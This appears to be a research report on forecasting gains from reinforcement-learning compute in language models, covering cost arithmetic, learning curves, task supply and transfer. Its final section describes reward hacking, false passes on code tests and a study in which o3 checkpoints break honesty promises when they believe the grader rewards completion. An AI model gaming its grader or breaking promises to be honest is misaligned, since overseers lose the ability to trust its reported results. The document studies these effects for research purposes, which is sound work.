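Ord's figures imply a larger effect. A GPT step takes two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and, by this estimate, six of RL compute, so the RL slope must be a third of the pretraining slope. For longer answers alone to produce this, answer length would have to grow with the square of the number of training steps. Longer answers might therefore explain part of the low slope, and something else, such as overfitting to a limited set of problems, would explain the rest. Longer answers could also explain less, since the factor of three depends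 on the doubtful exchange rates.

Information per attempt may matter more for the breadth of a model's abilities. Ord hypothesizes that RL can teach a narrow skill in great depth but provides too few bits to improve the many abilities it doesn't target. Pretraining on varied text improved those abilities without anyone having to choose them.

### The price of the next tenfold increase

Ord's argument about cost doesn't depend on the chain to 1,000,000. If ρ is RL compute divided by pretraining compute, ten times more RL multiplies total training compute by

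(1 + 10ρ)/(1 + ρ)

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Suppose the move from o1 to o3 took RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, as in Ord's illustration. OpenAI would have paid about 9% more for training to get a model that needed a third of the tokens for the same result. That would be well worth the cost for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, however, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

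xAI may have been the first large developer to reach equality. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a bar chart in which RL compute was about as large as pretraining compute. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's statement that it had spent ten times as much computational power on RL as for Grok 3. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

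To convey what another factor of 1,000,000 would mean, Ord imagines replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and running them on five years of the world's electricity production. (Starting from equality, total training compute would rise 500,000-fold, which makes no practical difference.)

It is harder than the table suggests to establish how close a developer is to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's RL used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining, measured in GPU-hours. Two other models with good reasoning scores used much less RL compute relative to pretraining, under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, although both first learned from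 reasoning that other models had written.

It also matters whether compute is measured in FLOP or in cost, because RL leaves more of a chip's capacity idle than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of peak capacity and pretraining 15% to 35%. At the midpoints, a FLOP of RL costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining. If a model used equal FLOP for each, increasing RL tenfold would multiply total FLOP by 5.5 but total cost by 7.

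The final training run is only part of a developer's research spending. Epoch AI found that it accounted for a minority of research and development compute at all three companies with usable data. If its share were 20% and other spending stayed constant, a final run costing 5.5 times as much would raise the research budget by a factor of 1.9. Larger runs probably need larger experiments too, so the real increase would be between 1.9 and 5.5 times.

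Epoch AI reached a similar view of the timing in *How far can reasoning models scale*, written months before Ord's essay, without estimating a slope. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 with ten times the RL compute. A developer can keep up that pace only until RL compute approaches that of the largest training runs. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI then estimated was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected RL to reach this limit perhaps within a year, and also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems.

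Slower growth in RL compute would greatly slow progress even if the return to compute stayed the same. At the o3 chart's rate of 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model gains 15.5 points in four months if compute grows at the early rate of tenfold every four months, but only 9.3 points in a year if compute grows fourfold a year. Anyone who extrapolated the trend against calendar time would miss this slowdown, because the learning curve would not have changed.

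### Log-linear gains, good news and bad

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was much more optimistic in February 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that other companies had reported maths scores rising log-linearly with the length of RL training. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks", not only maths contests.

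Two months later Meta published curves of this kind for its model Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems. Pass@16 is the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, and it would tend to stall if RL only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. Accuracy also rose smoothly on a separate set of tasks not used in training.

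Amodei has seen the curves and Ord has not, but Amodei was speaking as a chief executive about his company's own product, and he gave no slope, range of compute or list of tasks. Meta's curves are more informative, but the log-linear claim concerns problems the model trained on, and the horizontal axis counts steps, which can make the slope look steeper than it would against compute. Converting steps to compute is unusually difficult for Muse Spark because Meta penalised long reasoning, and on tests such as AIME the model's answers first got longer, then much shorter, then longer again.

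This is consistent with Ord's estimate, which is also log-linear. The same trend can support optimism, because the gains are steady and show no sign of levelling off, or pessimism, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase, raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute brings the same gain as raising it from 100% to 1,000%, but the first step multiplies total training compute by 1.09 and the second by 5.5.

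The disagreement is about how large the gain per tenfold increase in compute is, how quickly better recipes raise it, and whether the extra points justify the expense. Calling the curve log-linear doesn't settle any of these questions or rule out a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues class Meta's result among the straight lines that approximate a sigmoid, and note that the plateau usually appears only in a late stage that most runs never reach. Ord also takes the points on the o1 chart to be the middle of a larger S-curve.

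Patel objects to the confidence that optimists place in such trends. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that optimists are using the prestige of pretraining, where loss improved cleanly over many orders of magnitude, to support projections for RL, where no well-fitted public trend exists. The essay cites Ord's estimate as an example of the bearish results people get from the scarce public data. When Patel raised this point in the interview, Amodei answered that RL was showing the same scaling as pretraining, but offered no curve that an outsider could check.

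Patel is right that the public record contains no tested law for RL compute. Pretraining forecasts have succeeded at 300 times the compute used for fitting, while the RL forecasts described so far for language models mostly reach two or three times. But the lack of a tested law weakens Ord's pessimistic projection as much as optimistic ones. Ord extends a slope measured over two to four orders of magnitude across another six, and no RL result supports extrapolating that far.

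### Ord's forecast in December 2026

In an October 2025 essay, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from another tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November paper version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. He also softened his conclusion that we may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, writing instead that we may be losing it.

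Too little time has passed to test the main prediction. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose a developer had equal RL and pretraining compute in October 2025, held pretraining constant, let the cost of its final run grow at one of these rates, and put all the growth into RL. By December 2026, its RL compute would have grown to six to nine times its starting level, just short of the first of Ord's one or two increases. Cheaper chips would raise it somewhat further. Under Ord's forecast, models would therefore still improve in 2026, and the difficulty would come later.

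Some developers have scaled RL compute past pretraining compute, though with smaller models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20-fold on the pretrained model it had used before. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had, and that coding ability kept improving. Cursor measured this on its own benchmark and did not report the return per tenfold increase in compute. Still, it found the extra compute worthwhile beyond the point where Ord thought scaling RL stopped being good value. A smaller base model takes less RL compute to reach that point, so a developer with a much larger one might decide differently.

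At some laboratories, RL is still a small part of the cost of training. Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. At the price per FLOP that Epoch AI uses for DeepSeek's pretraining, pretraining the larger model would have cost roughly $15 million. RL would then have cost about a sixth as much as pretraining, and spending ten times as much on RL would multiply the total training cost by about 2.3. This rough calculation leaves out the intermediate training stage, but the factor of 5.5 would apply only if RL and pretraining were far closer in cost.

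Ord's expectation that most further gains from RL would require longer reasoning, and therefore higher costs for every use, has fared worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The newer model may not have used fewer tokens, since a faster system can generate more of them in less time, but users got a better result without a longer wait. Epoch AI had already described a similar trend. To reach about 27% on the FrontierMath test, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. Allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five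 to ten each year. At that rate, the high inference costs at a model's launch would not last long.

Ord's broader conclusion also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but developers have since returned to it. Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still bringing gains, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its earlier pretraining problems. According to *Composer 2.5*, Cursor did several rounds of RL on other companies' base models and is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. This fits Ord's view that RL alone becomes an inefficient use of compute, but contradicts the idea that developers have no other way to use training compute.

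### What the gains can be attributed to

The renewed pretraining makes the newest models less useful as evidence about RL. *GPT-6*, a page of estimates on the site LifeArchitect, dates the end of OpenAI's new pretraining run to around July 2026 and the RL that followed to August. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol combines gains from pretraining and RL, and outsiders would need the new model's score before RL to separate them. Even that score might not separate them cleanly. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* finds that a lower pretraining loss leads to better performance after RL, so some of the gain depends on both stages together. Shen and colleagues found the same in chess, where models with more pretraining also improved faster under RL. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a slope estimated from one base model, such as GPT-4o, will hold for the next.

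Releases that keep the base model fixed come closer to an experiment, but developers rarely change only the compute. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from Cognition that has the same pretrained base as SWE-1.5. Cognition had scaled its infrastructure to allow 100 times more RL compute, and the early version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. If this means 11 points and the run used all of the extra compute, each tenfold increase in compute added 5.5 points on average. But Cognition had also refined the algorithm and added many training environments, so the return to compute alone would be lower. The run was also unfinished and may have used much less than 100 times the compute, in which case the return would be higher. The new model also thinks for longer and takes more turns on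 hard problems, as one would expect from Ord's account.

The table compares the cases with the most public information.

| Comparison | Increase in RL compute | Same pretrained model? | Other known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | about 10× | yes, according to SemiAnalysis | recipe not public |
| Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 | 20× | yes | relies on thinking before it answers |
| SWE-1.5 to SWE-1.6 preview | up to 100× | yes | algorithm, environments, longer reasoning |
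| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | not public | probably not | not public |

Meta's later update, Muse Spark 1.2, has the same problem as SWE-1.6. Meta scaled up training compute on coding and widened the range of training environments at the same time, according to the announcement quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026).

Xiaomi's report is the best public evidence of the kind that Ord lacked, because it plots single runs against a labelled axis of cumulative RL cost. During RL, the larger model's score on the programming test DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. The base model and the general recipe stayed the same within each run, so these gains come from RL, though possibly in part through longer answers. The cost covers the whole RL loop, and for the larger model 43.8% of it went on generating attempts, 43.5% on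 updates and 12.7% on grading.

The starting and final scores don't give a return per tenfold increase in RL compute, since each run starts from zero. But Xiaomi has released its training records, so others can fit the points in between. Even a good fit would describe only two models and one company's recipe, so it could not show that the same slope holds at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose budgets are far larger.

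A well-measured slope would also apply mainly to the skills that developers choose to train. Ord has since argued that benchmark progress is a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than it was before reasoning models, because RL favours tasks with checkable answers that companies care about. Amodei expects the gains from RL to generalise as training broadens, because early language models began to generalise once developers trained them on a wide sample of the internet. Meta's held-out tasks are some evidence for Amodei's view, but Meta doesn't say how much they resemble the training problems. None of the public curves for frontier models measures the return to RL compute on tasks far from anything in training, which would be needed to settle the disagreement.

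## When the curve itself changes

A learning curve shows how one recipe performed on one set of tasks under one reward. If any of these changes, a forecast from the curve can be wrong even if the curve fit the earlier data perfectly. Developers replace their recipes between releases. Within a single run, the problems can become too easy to teach the model much, and the model may find unintended ways to earn reward. The pass rate on one test can also keep rising while the model gets worse at other tasks.

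### Better methods

A comparison of successive models can credit compute with gains that came from better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The constant k is the return to compute, and b rises as methods and data improve. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, developers needed roughly a sixth as much compute each year as the year before to reach a given capability.

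Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each trained with five times the compute of the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as the recent growth rate for the most compute-intensive models. Each year, the extra compute adds 0.27 to capability (0.168 × ln 5) and better methods add 0.30. A forecaster who attributes the whole 0.57 to compute would estimate a return of 0.81 per tenfold increase, although the true return is 0.39. The forecaster would then plan for 17 times the compute to gain one more unit of capability with the recipe held fixed, when the developer would need about 380 times.

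If compute grows by a factor c between two releases and efficiency by a factor g, the comparison overstates the return by a factor of

1 + ln g / ln c

With g = 6, that is 1.8 when compute grows tenfold and 3.6 when it only doubles, so the error is larger the more slowly compute grows. The error can even reverse the sign of the calculated return. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of benchmarks, so the return calculated from that pair would be negative.

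The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Over all three families, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no gain. Errors in the compute estimates add to the uncertainty. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. If outsiders credit recent models with too much compute, they underestimate the contribution of better methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

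None of these figures measures progress in RL methods, and there are good reasons not to use them for that purpose. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An efficiency figure based on loss would miss that gain. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the two models score 1.77 and 2.51, and closing the gap would take about 80 times the training compute at k = 0.168. The gain must come from some mixture of RL compute, better methods and longer answers, but their formula attributes everything the compute count does not explain to b alone. A forecaster who uses the sixfold figure to correct an RL trend may therefore subtract part of the return to RL that the correction was meant to isolate.

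Much of the progress in pretraining also came from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose less than twofold per year, far below sixfold. Better web data helps RL only indirectly, by improving the model that RL starts from.

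Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little at small budgets and much more at large ones. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Such an innovation makes the curve steeper, but the formula above assumes that k stays the same. In RL, a new method may also raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' precision fix raised the fitted ceiling of their baseline from 52% to 61%. If both ceilings are right, no amount of compute would have brought the old recipe to 60%, so a compute multiplier cannot express the gain.

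The general figure of sixfold a year would make little difference to OpenAI's o3 chart. It amounts to 1.8-fold over the four months between o1 and o3, which would lower the slope from 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute to 14.6. The correction is small because most of the chart's range comes from o1's own training. If RL methods improved tenfold in those months, the slope would be 12.4 points. OpenAI has not published what changed, so outsiders can't choose between these values.

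A new method can also change the trend across many developers' models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted held-out data on four measures of capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them, which it attributes to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had similarly found that a straight line fitted in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Their best estimate was that the slope nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the change comes several months before o1 and their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that contained none.

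The pace of improvement in RL could change for reasons that a curve fitted to past results would not capture. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such limits would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of RL instead. Laboratories could also use the waiting time to look for better training methods. In either case, forecasts based on past progress in RL methods would be too low.

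### The supply of tasks

An RL run can slow down because it runs out of useful problems, even if the recipe could still improve the model. With success rate p and n attempts at a problem, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures, and so teaches the model something, is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

A group of sixteen attempts is useful for training if it includes both successes and failures. The chance of this is 81% when the model solves the problem 90% of the time, but 15% when it solves it 99% of the time. A developer who keeps using the same problems as the model improves from 90% to 99% therefore needs 5.5 times as much compute for each useful group. This flattens the learning curve, and a fitted sigmoid will show the curve approaching its ceiling, even though harder problems could make it rise again.

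Repeating problems can also lead a model to memorise their answers, and a grader that checks only the final answer gives a memorised one full reward. In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, the model made about 15 million attempts at some 52,000 problems, or roughly 290 each. If they kept sixteen attempts per group, the run went through the whole set about 18 times. Their ceiling of 64.5% may therefore depend on that problem set as much as on the recipe. Nobody has repeated the run with fresh problems throughout to separate the two effects.

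In *LegoEnv* (2026), the training reward kept rising after the evaluation pass rate had stopped improving. The paper applied RL to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in 1,516 training environments, which are tasks with their own tools and automatic checks. The pass rate began at 37.6%, reached a band between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40, and then fluctuated within it. *LegoEnv* concludes that the model went on fitting its training environments after it had learned whatever would transfer. Extrapolating from the training reward would therefore have predicted gains that did not appear on the evaluation.

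This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the supply of tasks was the cause. The improvement over the original model was too small to be statistically significant, so the model may have learned little that transferred, and a larger collection of similar environments might not have helped.

Developers now use far more tasks than the academic experiments do. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes current practice as RL across about a million environments, with the largest runs using more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. RL compute has grown quickly too. Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three models spent on RL and on pretraining:

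| Model | Developer | Date | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | about 5% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | October 2026 | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | November 2026 | about 4 times (estimate) |

RL's share would be smaller if measured in FLOP. Lambert also reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and RL grow from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

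Beam's RL run generated more than 100 million attempts. That would be about 100 attempts per environment over a million environments, but about 1,900 per problem over the 52,000 problems Khatri and colleagues used, enough to leave the model little more to learn from many of them. A forecast for a tenfold larger run therefore needs an assumption about the number of tasks as well as the amount of compute. If the number of environments stays the same, the model will attempt each one ten times as often, and the old curve may no longer apply.

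Finding suitable tasks also takes compute. *LegoEnv* used eight teacher attempts per environment to select its tasks, or about 12,000 attempts for the environments it kept, plus more for those it rejected. A developer has to repeat this selection as the model improves, because tasks that were moderately difficult become too easy.

Adding more environments of the same kind does not fill gaps in what they train. Every request in *LegoEnv*'s environments requires the model to change something, so the model is never rewarded for declining a request that does not fit the available tools. After supervised training on these environments, two weaker models scored five to eight points lower on a test of that skill. This training was imitation rather than RL, but an RL reward with the same gap would also give a model no reason to decline.

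However, a model can expand the supply of tasks by writing its own practice problems, as Bailey and colleagues' model did for formal proofs. This is harder in subjects where a new task also needs a new, reliable grader.

### Transfer and the limits of the base model

RL can improve one model on subjects outside the training set and make another worse. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's open Gemma models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one improved and the other declined.

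They model RL as a shift between strategies, which could explain this. The preference for strategies that solve the training problems carries over to a new question to the extent that the question resembles those problems. In the limit of long training, only the strategies with the most support remain, and their proportions relative to one another don't change. Suppose the original model uses strategy A on a new question 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training supports A and B equally and more than C. A then rises to 62.5%, B rises to 37.5%, and C disappears. The success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B works on the new question, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works.

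The theory makes simplifying assumptions, including that the training problems share no features, and it describes an end point that real runs don't reach. Any loss in a real run would usually be partial. But the example shows why a smooth gain on one test is weak evidence about performance on another.

The same idea bears on whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model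 was about nine points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also tracked one training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, since the grader doesn't check the reasoning. To test for this, they read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 questions it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution contained valid reasoning.

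A made-up test shows how both measures can be right. The base model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. RL changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. A problem with success rate p counts as solved within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives these averages:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Pass@5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 96% | 100% |
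| After RL | 30% | 61% | 99.7% |

RL nearly triples the pass rate and cuts pass@256 by more than a third, yet the model can still solve almost every problem within 5,000 attempts. A lower pass@k means that some solutions have become rarer, but the model may still be able to produce them.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported that prolonged RL training expands what a model can solve, contrary to Yue and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues found both effects. In maths, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, training on maths raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The Gemma model's pass@1024 also rose on BoxNet, but its pass@1 fell.

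The training data could also reverse the result. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the Qwen model's coverage at many attempts moved in opposite directions depending on whether it was trained on maths alone or on maths plus 5,000 programming problems. On AIME 2025, the same maths training moved coverage in opposite directions for the Qwen and Gemma models. Cheng and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with *ProRL*, because large gains in coverage tend to appear where the base model started low.

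Coverage can widen without the model learning new strategies, though. Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@N depends mainly on problems with success rates near 1/N. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 87%. The model could already produce the solution before RL, but it would rarely have appeared in a test of ordinary size. The BoxNet result is therefore evidence against the claim that RL always narrows coverage, but it can't show that RL created an ability the model lacked.

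If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's pass@k at large k is an upper limit on what RL can reach, and a developer can measure it before training begins. They use pass@256 to estimate this limit. In their comparison of RL algorithms, pass@1 after training was still about 43 points below it with every algorithm, so even on their view the base model was not yet limiting these runs. A fitted ceiling well below the base model's pass@256 is therefore more likely due to the recipe or the data than to the base model.

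If *ProRL* is right, a limit measured before RL can be too low, at least where the base model rarely succeeds. On BoxNet, the trained model's pass@1024 was 51%, compared with the base model's 34%, so 34% was not a limit on coverage. But forecasts are usually of pass@1, and the trained model's pass@1 was only 9.9%, still well below the supposed limit.

The limit also depends on how many attempts the compute budget allows, because a base model's pass@k keeps rising with k. RL can reinforce a rare solution only after the model has produced it. If the success rate on a problem stays at 1 in 10,000, 290 attempts give a 3% chance of at least one success, and 1,900 attempts give 17%. These chances could rise if the model improves on related problems, or fall if its strategies narrow. A larger run can therefore find solutions that a smaller run would miss, and a ceiling fitted to the smaller run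 would not account for them.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger RL runs would overtake the base model. Giving each problem 32 attempts in training instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They also found that distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. A developer can thus raise a limit without changing RL itself.

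Current training pipelines make the limit harder to define. Lambert describes an intermediate stage before RL in which models learn step-by-step reasoning from worked examples, and doubts that true base models, with little of this ability, still exist. In some pipelines, developers use RL to train several specialist models and then distil them into one. The final model's abilities come partly from RL on other models, so its own starting point and RL compute don't fully account for them.

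### When the reward parts from the goal

So far this report has treated the pass rate as a measure of real success. But a grader only approximates what the developer wants, and a model trained hard enough against it may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the intended task. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for reward models, which are neural networks that predict human judgments of a model's answers. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, in place of human judgments, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the scores from the large one rose and then fell.

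For RL, they described the true score with

R(d) = d · (α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are fitted constants. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e^(α/β), so a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best point loses everything it gained. This problem was less severe with larger reward models. Because the formula predicts the score from d, forecasting from compute also requires an estimate of how quickly d grows with training compute.

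A sigmoid or log-linear law fitted to a reward model's score might forecast that score well and still be wrong about the quality of the model's outputs. RLVR avoids part of this problem, because a program that compares a number with the correct one is much harder to exploit than a neural network. Programming tasks are more vulnerable, because tests cover only some of the ways code can fail, and the model may find a way to pass them without solving the task.

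Suppose a model's measured pass rate rises from 65% to 75% during a run. At the first point, it gets a false pass on 10% of the tasks it hasn't really solved, and at the second on 40%. If the true rate is t and the share of false passes among real failures is e, the measured rate is

m = t + e · (1 − t)

The true rate is then 61% at the first point and 58% at the second, so the model has become slightly worse while its measured score has risen by ten points. Only an independent check of the solutions would reveal the decline.

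A model may also solve its tasks properly because it expects the grader to reward that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same. To tell them apart, the researchers took checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 RL run without safety training and changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are swapped.

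They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader across 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests that the models had not merely become more obedient to the documents in general.

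The strength of the o3 trend varied between evaluations, and the invented documents may have favoured one side in ways the researchers didn't notice. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication attempt that failed to find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. RL therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. The failed replication doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because the two models' training differed in many ways. But the amount of RL compute alone is unlikely to predict how much reward-seeking a model will show.

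Reward-seeking could make a good forecast misleading without visibly bending the curve. The pass rate may follow the forecast exactly as long as the grader works, while the model may behave differently where the grader is poor or missing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this distinction grew during training. Some of the reward can also depend on reward-seeking. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the training reward fell.

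More varied tasks could ease the shortage of training material, but they may not solve this problem, even though a trick that works in one environment usually fails in another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

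Simple counting makes the prediction plausible. If a developer divides a million attempts equally among 100 kinds of environment, a trick that works in only one kind can earn reward in at most 10,000 attempts. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in all million. Useful habits, such as checking an answer before submitting it, could too, so the counting gives no reason to expect training to favor the bad habit over them. Højmark and colleagues add that variety alone can't remove reward-seeking as long as it earns the same reward as honest work. A developer who adds environments may therefore increase both transfer and reward-seeking, and the pass rate would show only the improvement in transfer.
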